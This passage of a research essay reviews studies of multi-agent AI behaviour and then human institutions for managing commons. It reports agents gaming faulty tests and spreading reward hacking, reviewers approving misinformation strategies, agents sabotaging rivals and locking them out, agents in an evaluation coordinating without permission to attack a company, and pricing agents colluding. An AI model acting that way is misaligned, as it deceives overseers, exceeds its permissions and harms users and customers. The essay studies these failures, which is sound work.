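Adding reviewers may not solve the problem, since the software teams already had them. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced method, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work if it passed. Having a reviewer may even make the other agents less careful, if each treats ethics as someone else's job.

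Shen and colleagues say they ran mitigation experiments and found that simple review did not close the gap, but they give no design or figures. Their conclusion leaves remedies such as monitoring agents to future work. The case against review therefore rests mostly on the transcripts. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating if nobody tells them to look for it. A reviewer told to compare the finished product with the original request might do better than the reviewers in the software teams.

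### Did the graders or the tasks create the gap?

AI graders might reward cautious wording instead of ethical plans. To check this, Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which system had written each one. The raters had to ignore a proposal's tone and judge what would happen if a company followed it. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave proposals from single agents an average of 0.72 and those from organisations 0.38. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Leaving out the refusals hardly changed the human averages.

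The raters were members of the public, and only one read each proposal. Their ratings are good evidence that the gap exists but weaker evidence of its size. The software results, which don't depend on graders, show a gap in the same direction.

The choice of tasks matters more. Shen and colleagues set business goals against ethical ones, and told the business graders to mark down any proposal that switched to an easier or more ethical problem. An agent that declined to do what the bank wanted was therefore bound to score higher on ethics and lower on business. This can't explain why organisations and single agents responded differently to the same request, but it means the gap could be much smaller in ordinary work, where the harmful option is often not the most profitable one.

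The researchers tried 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and others with none, and found that the way a team was organised had only small effects on its ethics. Coding teams of two, four and eight agents all scored about 0.75 to 0.85 for ethics, while single agents scored about 0.95.

### What changed with newer models

The gap varied much more from model to model. Claude Sonnet 4's gap was similar to Opus 4.1's. GPT-4.1 had none, because its single agents also scored poorly on ethics. Organisations of GPT-5 mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so a single agent frequently did better on business.

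Shen and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had evaluated for safety as an agent. The table shows how much lower organisations scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The ethics gap between single agents and organisations almost disappeared in the consultancy and the hospital, but so did the organisations' advantage on business, which fell from 0.55 to 0.06 in the consultancy. On the news task, single agents and organisations both became more ethical by about 0.21, so the gap didn't change. A few Opus 4.5 organisations still wrote very unethical proposals about a car factory and an election, which the averages don't show.

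*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, an earlier workshop version of the study, reported greater misalignment "across all settings". The later title changes "are" to "can be", which fits the mixed results better. Shen and colleagues now accept that not all AI organisations are less ethical than their members. Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, so current models may score quite differently.

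### Cheating that spreads

The ranking agent in the news team may never have received the limit on misinformation. But agents can also break a rule in their own instructions after seeing a teammate break it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments, each with a design and analysis fixed in advance. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how someone grades the work.

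The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test. For example, a test for a program that adds numbers might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. Correct code would fail this test, but an agent could cheat by writing code that returns 5 for this one sum. The instructions forbade this kind of cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from OpenAI. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where they could see the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

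In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the record was empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, saying that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. Of the single agents given the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and didn't get the sentence. So the first cheating came mainly from the instructions, not from being in a team.

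A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record and measured how many agents cheated.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Each column is a response function, like those forecasters measured for opinions and security alerts, and nearly all of the rise comes with the first cheat. This makes a small individual failure rate much more serious in a team. If 16 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating on their own, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93^16, or 69%. One accepted cheat is enough to lead most of the others to cheat. The real chance may be lower than 69%, because copies of a model may tend to cheat on the same problems.

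An accepted cheat could spread because other agents take it as permission or because it shows them a method that works, and there is evidence for both. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer that read the code did much better than the reviewers in Shen and colleagues' software teams, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who saw it cheated.

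The habit of cheating partly carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the effect came mostly from what remained in the conversation.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without any labels, and each network contained one planted agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a prediction based on how cheating spread on the first problem would have been badly wrong.

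Every experiment used programming problems with a test that agents could pass only by cheating, and most started with a cheat that Vaid had planted. The results show how strongly agents respond to a cheat under those conditions, but not how often cheating starts in ordinary work.

### Teams that don't use what they know

A team can also fail when all its members follow the rules. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Each agent held some information that the others lacked.

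As an invented example, suppose all four agents know the same three facts in favour of Alice, and each also knows a different fact in favour of Bob. If all the facts are equally important, each agent sees a 3 to 1 case for Alice. But together they know four facts in favour of Bob and only three in favour of Alice, so they should choose Bob. They can find this out only if they share the facts that they alone know and give weight to what the others tell them.

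A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 reached a majority for the right option about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Human groups have the same weakness, because their discussions tend to focus on what everyone already knows. The agents' failure resembles the information cascade outside the restaurants, except that the agents could tell one another everything they knew.

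In a second experiment, Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents had a discussion forum and a shared code repository. To change the game, an agent had to propose an edit and get it merged into the main version.

Larger teams of the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, merged a much smaller share of their changes. Teams of 80 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few of them, because agents often abandoned changes that conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files and hardly worked with the others. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes.

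Telling the agents which teams to form, or putting one of them in charge, made little difference, and all the games were bad. The agents had difficulty partly because copies of one model tend to have the same idea at the same time. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name.

### An unplanned team at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to work separately during an OpenAI evaluation coordinated without permission and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It is unclear how much the agents' influence on one another contributed to this.

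Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI found the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible. OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave them. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that the agents were probably looking for ways to cheat before they found one another. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knew how much alignment training they had received. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents played an important part in how they behaved.

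The outside investigators warned that their analysis might overstate how much the agents coordinated, according to *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026). Agents with the same training or similar instructions may have had the same idea independently. Some agents also declined to join in or challenged the others. We therefore can't tell from this incident whether the group caused well-behaved agents to misbehave or brought together agents that would have misbehaved anyway.

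### Teams that correct mistakes

Agents can also influence one another for the better. Vaid tested warnings in which an honest agent named the faulty test and repeated the rule in the team chat. When the record showed a cheat but not whether the system had accepted it, 54 of 84 agents cheated without a warning and 18 of 84 with one. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings.

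The effect of a warning depended heavily on when and where it appeared. Once the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A note that an honest agent left above its own code, instead of in the chat, made almost no difference. In the large networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

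All 84 Claude Opus 5.5 agents that saw an accepted cheat followed the rule and reported the faulty test, without needing a warning. This result doesn't show that Claude models in general resist bad examples. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Teams can also correct honest mistakes, as some of El and colleagues' simulated communities did on maths problems.

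### Does alignment compose?

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment does not generally "compose", because aligned individual systems can form a problematic collective. Anderson similarly argues that a group of safe agents is often not a safe group. The experiments support this as a warning, since a developer who tested only single Opus 4.1 agents would have been far too optimistic about the consultancy. But it is not a general law, since Opus 4.5 organisations treated sepsis patients almost as well as single agents did, and a cheating teammate did not corrupt Opus 5.5.

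Some of the single agents may also not have been well aligned to begin with. The single agent on the news task recommended four times as much misinformation as its instructions allowed. GPT-5.6 Luna rarely cheated alone, but adding one sentence about how the system accepted code made almost half its agents cheat, still without teammates. Redwood Research reports that AI models' accounts of their own work on very hard tasks are often extremely misleading. Some apparent failures of teamwork may therefore be individual weaknesses that an easy audit missed.

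Großmann warns against inferring misalignment from a bad outcome, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident. Researchers have to set the standard for good behavior in advance, as both main studies did. Shen and colleagues used Claude's constitution, and Vaid used an explicit rule against cheating.

The problems in those studies also require different kinds of testing. Each of Vaid's cheating agents broke a rule in its own instructions. A developer could find this weakness by showing a single agent a made-up record in which a teammate cheated and the work was accepted, and Vaid recommends that developers let agents see graded work from others during evaluations. Testing one agent makes it harder to find the problem when an agent in the consultancy correctly projects the revenue from a harmful plan, or when a group never mentions the facts that would have changed its decision. Each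 agent's work may look fine on its own, so the tests have to cover the whole team.

Better individual training can still help a team that lags behind its members. Organisations of Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher on ethics than a single Opus 4.1 agent on all three kinds of task, even the news task, where the gap between one agent and a team had not shrunk.

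## What happens when AI agents serve different people?

Agents in a team work towards one goal, but agents that serve different people may share only a computer, a road or a market. Each can do its job properly, for a user who means no harm, and still get in the way of the others.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic tested what happens when agents' jobs conflict. It told three copies of a Claude model to convert the same Python program, each into a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

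All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. Other conflicts ended when all but one agent gave up or all three agreed to a truce, and some never ended. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or not at all, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that made peace typically realised that the others had conflicting orders, not hostile intentions. Many then apologised, cleaned up and asked for a person to step in.

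The 98% figure does not cover what happened before the truce. In some runs, a Mythos agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. A truce could also leave users with less than they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest to see which language made the program perform best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The other two agents accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions. The program could end up in only one language, so someone had to be disappointed, but the users might have preferred to settle the matter themselves.

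### The same choice at the same moment

Users' aims are often compatible, but the system they share can't serve everyone at once. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about 1 in 20,000.

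In another experiment, agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as Ann and Ben's choice at the concert. They could talk to one another, but they all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time, which ruined their scores.

Anthropic blames both results on a lack of variety. Copies of a model with similar instructions tend to do the same thing in the same situation, whereas people would do many different things. For example, when Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. One person's bad decision usually does limited damage, and other people's different decisions may offset it, but the same bad decision made by every copy affects the whole system at once.

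The arithmetic is easy to see with traffic. Suppose 50 commuters each choose between two identical roads, A and B. A road takes 60 minutes if half of them use it and 100 minutes if they all do. Each commuter is equally likely to choose either road, so 25 take road A on average. But the number on a given day varies around 25, and its variance (the average squared distance from 25) depends on how closely their choices are linked. If any two commuters' choices have a correlation of ρ, the variance is

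50 × ¼ × (1 + 49ρ).

With these roads, the average journey takes 60 minutes plus 0.064 minutes for each unit of variance.

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the number on road A | Typical distance from 25 | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 12.5 | 3.5 | 60.8 minutes |
| 0.1 | 74 | 8.6 | 64.7 minutes |
| 1 (identical) | 625 | 25 | 100 minutes |

Every commuter in the table uses each road half the time, so watching only one of them would not reveal whether they choose independently or all choose alike. Doubling the number of commuters doubles the variance if they choose independently but quadruples it if they all choose alike.

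In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran this game with 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini. Each day the agents saw a message naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, and journeys took 64 minutes on average. The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the message and switch to that road, so it might become congested, and the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents crowded onto one road and stayed there, apparently because each expected the others to leave.

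With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. None of the ten groups escaped this pattern in 100 rounds. The roads are better evidence for Anthropic's explanation than the job queue, because agents on the roads lost by doing what the others did. In the queue, each agent could gain by sending more requests, so a varied group might have flooded the system too. Varying what the agents knew also shortened journeys. When Ezaki and colleagues warned 5 of 20 agents and gave the rest only the previous day's travel times, journeys took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when they warned nobody and 95 when they warned everyone.

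The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes to journeys with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini did better when it could reason before answering, with journeys of 70 to 75 minutes. But agents using a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. All the prompts told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to reason their way into worse choices.

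Groups of 20 people did not have this problem. Their journeys took about 62 minutes whether they saw the warning or just the travel times. Some people usually took the road that had been less crowded and others usually avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people's journeys averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80. If these had been real journeys, people who let an agent choose their route would have travelled for longer than those who chose for themselves.

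### When sameness helps

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) points out that sameness helps agents when they need to match, such as when they choose a meeting place, and hurts them when they need to spread out. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), Yuan, Fang and colleagues had two copies of a model collect coloured balls without communicating. A copy got a ball only if the other didn't reach for it in the same step. With no randomness in their choices, the copies never finished, because they reached for the same ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference.

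The agents did much better when the prompt told them to use these labels and the visible task to work out how to divide the work. Because they reasoned alike, they tended to arrive at the same division. On tasks where agents had to spread out, match or do both, agents given this prompt succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other.

Using models from several companies should add variety, but perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are large or come from the same company. According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), estimates of excess agreement depend on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models, and can almost disappear when that baseline changes.

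Variety can also do harm. In Johnson's *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), seven agents competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. When it could serve fewer than about half of them, a varied group that learned from experience overloaded it more often than agents that flipped coins independently, but the varied group did better when it could serve more. However, Johnson had set the coins' odds to match the capacity, which gave the coin-flippers a considerable advantage, and the other agents used tiny models that are years out of date.

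### Five agents and a lake

Crowding on Hardin's pasture today reduces its capacity tomorrow, unlike crowding in the queue or on the roads. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation of this problem. In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit.

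If each agent takes 10 tons, the 50 tons left grow back to 100, so the agents can take the same catch every month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, which isn't enough for another catch of the same size.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53% of runs, and most models never did. The researchers thought most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined groups of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

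Models have improved since then, but unevenly. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models on a version of the lake where each agent needs 7 tons a month and leaves the game for good if its catch and savings fall short. The agents could talk, and in some runs they could pass binding laws. In runs without laws, the lake lasted 12 months with at least one agent left 72.5% of the time, and all five agents survived 52.5% of the time.

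The results behind these averages varied widely by model, though Rehm ran each model only five times. All five GPT-5.4 Mini agents survived every run, while the lake collapsed in every Claude Haiku 4.5 run, after an average of fewer than three months. Mistral Large 3 agents never overfished, but on average fewer than two of the five were left at the end, because the others had caught less than they needed. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) is also about taking too little from a shared resource.

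In another version, Rehm let the lake's capacity shrink until it could no longer feed five agents. The lake lasted in only 20% of runs, and no group survived intact. GPT-5.4 Mini failed every time, although it had a perfect record when fish were plentiful.

### Sellers that stop competing

Everyone who depends on the lake gains when the agents learn to cooperate. But when sellers in a market cooperate, they gain by charging their customers more, as the ten bakers would have if they had stopped undercutting one another.

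Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each agent the same amount, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers, which a regulator would have missed by looking only for secret messages.

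LLM pricing agents can collude without being told to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) compares two prompts that don't mention coordination. Agents given a prompt that emphasised long-run profit set very high prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge. Agents told that lower prices can increase sales set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. The first group already knew that lower prices increase sales, so the wording seems to have changed the agents' approach rather than their knowledge.

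The way a seller uses the model can matter as much as the prompt. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper one gets all the customers. Agents that read the full price history and named one price each round could keep prices high. Other agents received a summary of their own past profits and set the probability of charging each price in a range, updating those probabilities only occasionally. When these agents competed with each other, prices moved towards the competitive level.

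Older pricing algorithms, which don't use language models, mostly ended up close to that level too. Bichler and colleagues conclude that inspecting a pricing agent's model and prompt is not enough to tell whether it will compete. They avoid the word "collusion" because high prices alone may not meet its legal definition.

Reading the agents' reasoning may not reveal the problem either. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers and measured how closely the structure of each model's written reasoning matched the way it set prices. The model with the closest match still kept prices above the competitive level.

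These high prices can be fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of identical, patient agents kept prices high, and that differences between agents generally weakened this collusion. But pairing a large model with a small one could strengthen it, because the small one followed the large one's lead. A simple instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost, so the agents were able to compete but had no reason to when told to maximise profit.

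### Bad agents or a bad situation?

An agent that drains a shared resource may be greedy or short-sighted, or it may be in a situation where most agents would do the same. To tell which, researchers have to keep the agents the same and change only the situation. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) does this most cleanly.

In their simulation, four copies of a model each managed electricity for a different user, with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. They shared a reserve that refilled fastest when half full. The agents were told to maintain their own user's supply for as long as possible, and that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for the whole group. They couldn't communicate. After using their own surplus, they needed a total of 11 units a round from the reserve. The researchers varied only how fast the reserve refilled.

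| Most the reserve could regain in a round | What happened to the reserve |
|---|---|
| 13.75 units | All three models kept it at a healthy level |
| 11 units | All three kept it at or very near a healthy level |
| 10 units | All three let it fall too low |
| 9.17 units | It ran empty, or almost empty, in 29 of 30 runs |

The situation therefore determined whether there was any harm. Someone who tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 only when energy was plentiful would have found nothing wrong.

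But the agents could have avoided this harm despite the scarcity, by switching off less important devices or putting more of their surplus into the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a planner acting for the whole group could have kept the reserve healthy. Even purely self-interested players could have done so if they valued supply in each round at 95% of supply in the round before. At 90%, they would have drained the reserve about as badly as the agents did.

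Selfishness alone therefore did not explain the result. The agents acted as if they were impatient, which harmed their own users, because nearly all the later shortages fell in the second half of the run. The researchers could not tell whether the agents gave the future too little weight, planned badly or misunderstood how the reserve refilled. Giving the agents more time to reason greatly reduced the problem for Gemini but did not help the other two.

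Rehm's lake offers the opposite comparison. Different models faced the same situation, and their results ranged from complete success to complete failure. Under Anthropic's three conflicting orders, one model also mostly reached truces, while others mostly used force or ended in deadlock. Good conduct by individual agents can therefore prevent much of the harm, but an audit has to put agents under scarcity or conflict to find out whether they are capable of it.

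### Evidence from real deployments

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations. Anthropic based the conversion experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but did not report how often such conflicts happen. It expects real-world agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would.

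Surveys of the risks also rely heavily on imagined cases. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), for example, describes hypothetical scenarios for a future power grid in which trading agents follow one another and sellers keep electricity prices high.

Evidence may first appear in pricing. Bichler and colleagues report that software companies already offer designs for shop agents that can prepare price changes for a person to approve. A shop owner could catch an obvious mistake, but has little reason to reject a price that is high because the shop next door has stopped competing.

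## What has steered human societies, and why do such attempts fail?

A driver who takes the new road in Braess's example saves 5 minutes and makes the other drivers lose 40. A government could charge her for the delay or close the road. The drivers could agree on rules among themselves, or someone could try to change what they consider normal driving. People have tried all four methods on many kinds of problem, with very mixed results.

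### Charging for the harm

In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing people on the harm they do to others. To find the right charge for a road, suppose *n* drivers use it and each journey takes t(n) minutes. Total travel time is then n × t(n). One more car increases the total by

t(n) + n × t′(n),

where t′(n) is the time that an extra car adds to each journey. The extra driver spends the first t(n) minutes in her own car. The rest falls on other people, so she should pay for n × t′(n) minutes.

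Each narrow road in Braess's example takes 1 minute for every 100 cars, so t′(n) is a hundredth of a minute. At the planner's target of 2,250 cars on each narrow road, an extra car delays the others by 22.5 minutes in total. If everyone values a minute at 10 cents, the charge for each narrow road should be $2.25.

A driver on either of the old routes then travels for 67.5 minutes and pays one charge, equivalent to 22.5 minutes, for a total of 90. A driver who uses the new road travels for 45 minutes and pays two charges, which also comes to 90. Nobody can gain by switching, so the arrangement that used to require orders is now a Nash equilibrium.

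However, drivers lost only 80 minutes each before the charge, so they gain from it only if the revenue benefits them. The charge raises the equivalent of 25.3 minutes per driver, and returning this equally would reduce each driver's loss to 64.7 minutes. Drivers who expect the government to waste the money therefore have good reason to oppose the charge.

In January 2006, Stockholm began charging drivers 1 to 2 euros each time they crossed the boundary of the inner city on a weekday, up to 6 euros a day (Eliasson, 2014, *The Stockholm congestion charges*). The planners chose an amount they hoped would cut traffic across the boundary by 10% to 15%, rather than trying to match the charge to the harm the traffic caused.

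| Period | Charge | Traffic compared with 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| January to July 2006 | On | 21% lower |
| August 2006 to August 2007 | Off | 5% to 10% lower |
| Rest of 2007 | On | 19% lower |
| 2010 | On | 19% lower |
| 2013 | On | 22% lower |

This is unusually good evidence for a single city, because traffic across the boundary had barely changed for about 15 years before the charge. It then fell when the city introduced the charge, recovered when the city suspended it, and fell again when the city brought it back. The city also added bus services, but they explain almost none of the fall. Delays on the main roads fell by about a third in the morning rush and by half in the afternoon.

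The planners correctly predicted the direction of the effect but underestimated its size. Asking drivers might not have helped, because they did not notice about three quarters of the reduction in their trips. Most of those who crossed the boundary on a given day did so three days a week or less, and they could easily make a few fewer trips without keeping count.

New York introduced a similar charge in January 2025. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* that it raised speeds in the charging zone by 11%. Speeds also rose on roads outside the zone, so many drivers who paid nothing had faster journeys. A panelist quoted in NYU Tandon's *Has New York's congestion pricing reduced congestion?* said the early results were just what the models had predicted.

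The design of New York's charge could still be better. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that it falls much more heavily on private cars than on taxis and deliveries, although private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone. The effect of a charge can also change over time. According to *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, drivers became more sensitive to the price in Stockholm but less sensitive in Gothenburg, which introduced its charge in 2013.

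### A fine that made parents later

In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any children whose parents were late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. They cancelled it twelve weeks later without explanation. The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre each week.

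| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine doubled lateness, and cancelling it did not bring lateness back down. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not choose between them. One is that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and perhaps feared that the centre would exclude their child. They inferred from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, and they still believed this after the centre cancelled it.

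The other explanation is that the fine changed how parents saw lateness. A teacher who stays late for free is doing the parents a favour, and decent people don't take advantage of favours. Once the teacher's extra time has a price, parents can buy as much of it as they like without feeling guilty. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini had to add that parents kept treating the teacher's time as something for sale, even at a price of zero.

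They also pointed out that a parent who is the only one late keeps a teacher at work, while a parent who is late along with five others adds almost nothing to the teacher's burden. A centre may therefore have two equilibria, one where nearly all parents are punctual and another where many are late. The fine may have moved the centres from the first to the second, as temporary pressure can do to a group with two stable states.

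Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, reported the same pattern in ten other centres. Lateness rose most among families who had often been late before the fine. In online surveys, however, people who only imagine such a fine say it would make them late less often, as standard economics predicts.

Fines can also reduce lateness. In 2013 the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who were late to collect children from its 32 leisure centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents about the scheme and justified it by the burden on staff, not the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Haifa's scheme differed in all these ways, so we can't tell which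 of them mattered.

Stockholm's congestion charge reduced traffic, as one would expect if people respond to prices. The same reasoning would have predicted that fining parents in Haifa for collecting their children late from daycare would make them more punctual, but more of them came late. Stockholm's drivers were delaying strangers, so the charge had little goodwill to displace. Haifa's parents already had a reason to be punctual, and the fine seems to have weakened it.

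### Users who make their own rules

Many real users of a commons make their own rules, unlike Hardin's herdsmen. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues searched hundreds of case studies for ones detailed enough to compare. Of 44 groups of coastal fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and no government managed any of them.

One of the best comparisons comes from Nepal, where some irrigation systems belong to the farmers who use them and others to the government. Ostrom's colleagues compared them, allowing for differences in the environment, and later extended the comparison to 229 systems. Farmer-run systems were generally in better repair, produced more rice and delivered more water to the fields at the far end of the canal. Nobody assigned systems to farmers at random, so some of the difference may have other causes.

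Ostrom had hoped to find out which rules worked, but successful groups used too many different ones. The case studies contained 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do. She therefore looked for more general features that lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked. She called these features design principles:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
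- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most of the people affected can help to change the rules.
- The people who monitor the users and the resource are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government accepts the users' right to make rules.
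- Where the resource is part of a larger system, local bodies operate within larger ones.

A later review of more than 100 studies found that about two thirds supported the principles. The principles offer a pattern prediction, meaning they can help a forecaster judge whether a fishery's institutions are likely to last, but not how many fish its members will catch or which rules they will choose.

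In the laboratory, researchers can change one feature at a time. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) studied groups of eight students who could put tokens into a safe investment or a shared pool. The pool paid well at first but less as the group put in more. The group earned most when it put in 36 tokens. At the Nash equilibrium it would put in 64 and get about 40% of the possible gain from the pool. Groups whose members couldn't talk to each other put in even more than 64.

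Talking helped a great deal, even though nobody could enforce a promise. Students agreed on how much to put in and mostly kept to it. If the total was too high, they scolded the unknown culprits at the next meeting. When students couldn't talk but could pay to fine one another, they used the pool better but spent so much on fines that they lost most of the benefit. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, earning about 90% of the maximum even after subtracting the fines.

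Rules from outside can restrain people less than conversation does. In a similar experiment in Colombia, villagers decided how much time to spend harvesting a forest. In five villages people could talk face to face, and in five others they had an official limit with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round. Those under the limit harvested more. As in Haifa, a weak penalty may have displaced people's own reasons for restraint.

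### Where self-government breaks down

Members of a group can also use penalties against the people who help it. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, ran a public goods game with 16 groups around the world. Players could pay to punish one another after seeing what each had contributed. In some places they punished only those who gave little, but in others they punished generous players just as much, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines.

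This sometimes cancelled the benefit of punishment. *Anti-social Punishment*, a summary of the study, lists seven cities, including Athens, Istanbul and Minsk, where the option to punish left contributions roughly unchanged. Someone who had tested the rule only in cities where it raised contributions would have been wrong to recommend it everywhere.

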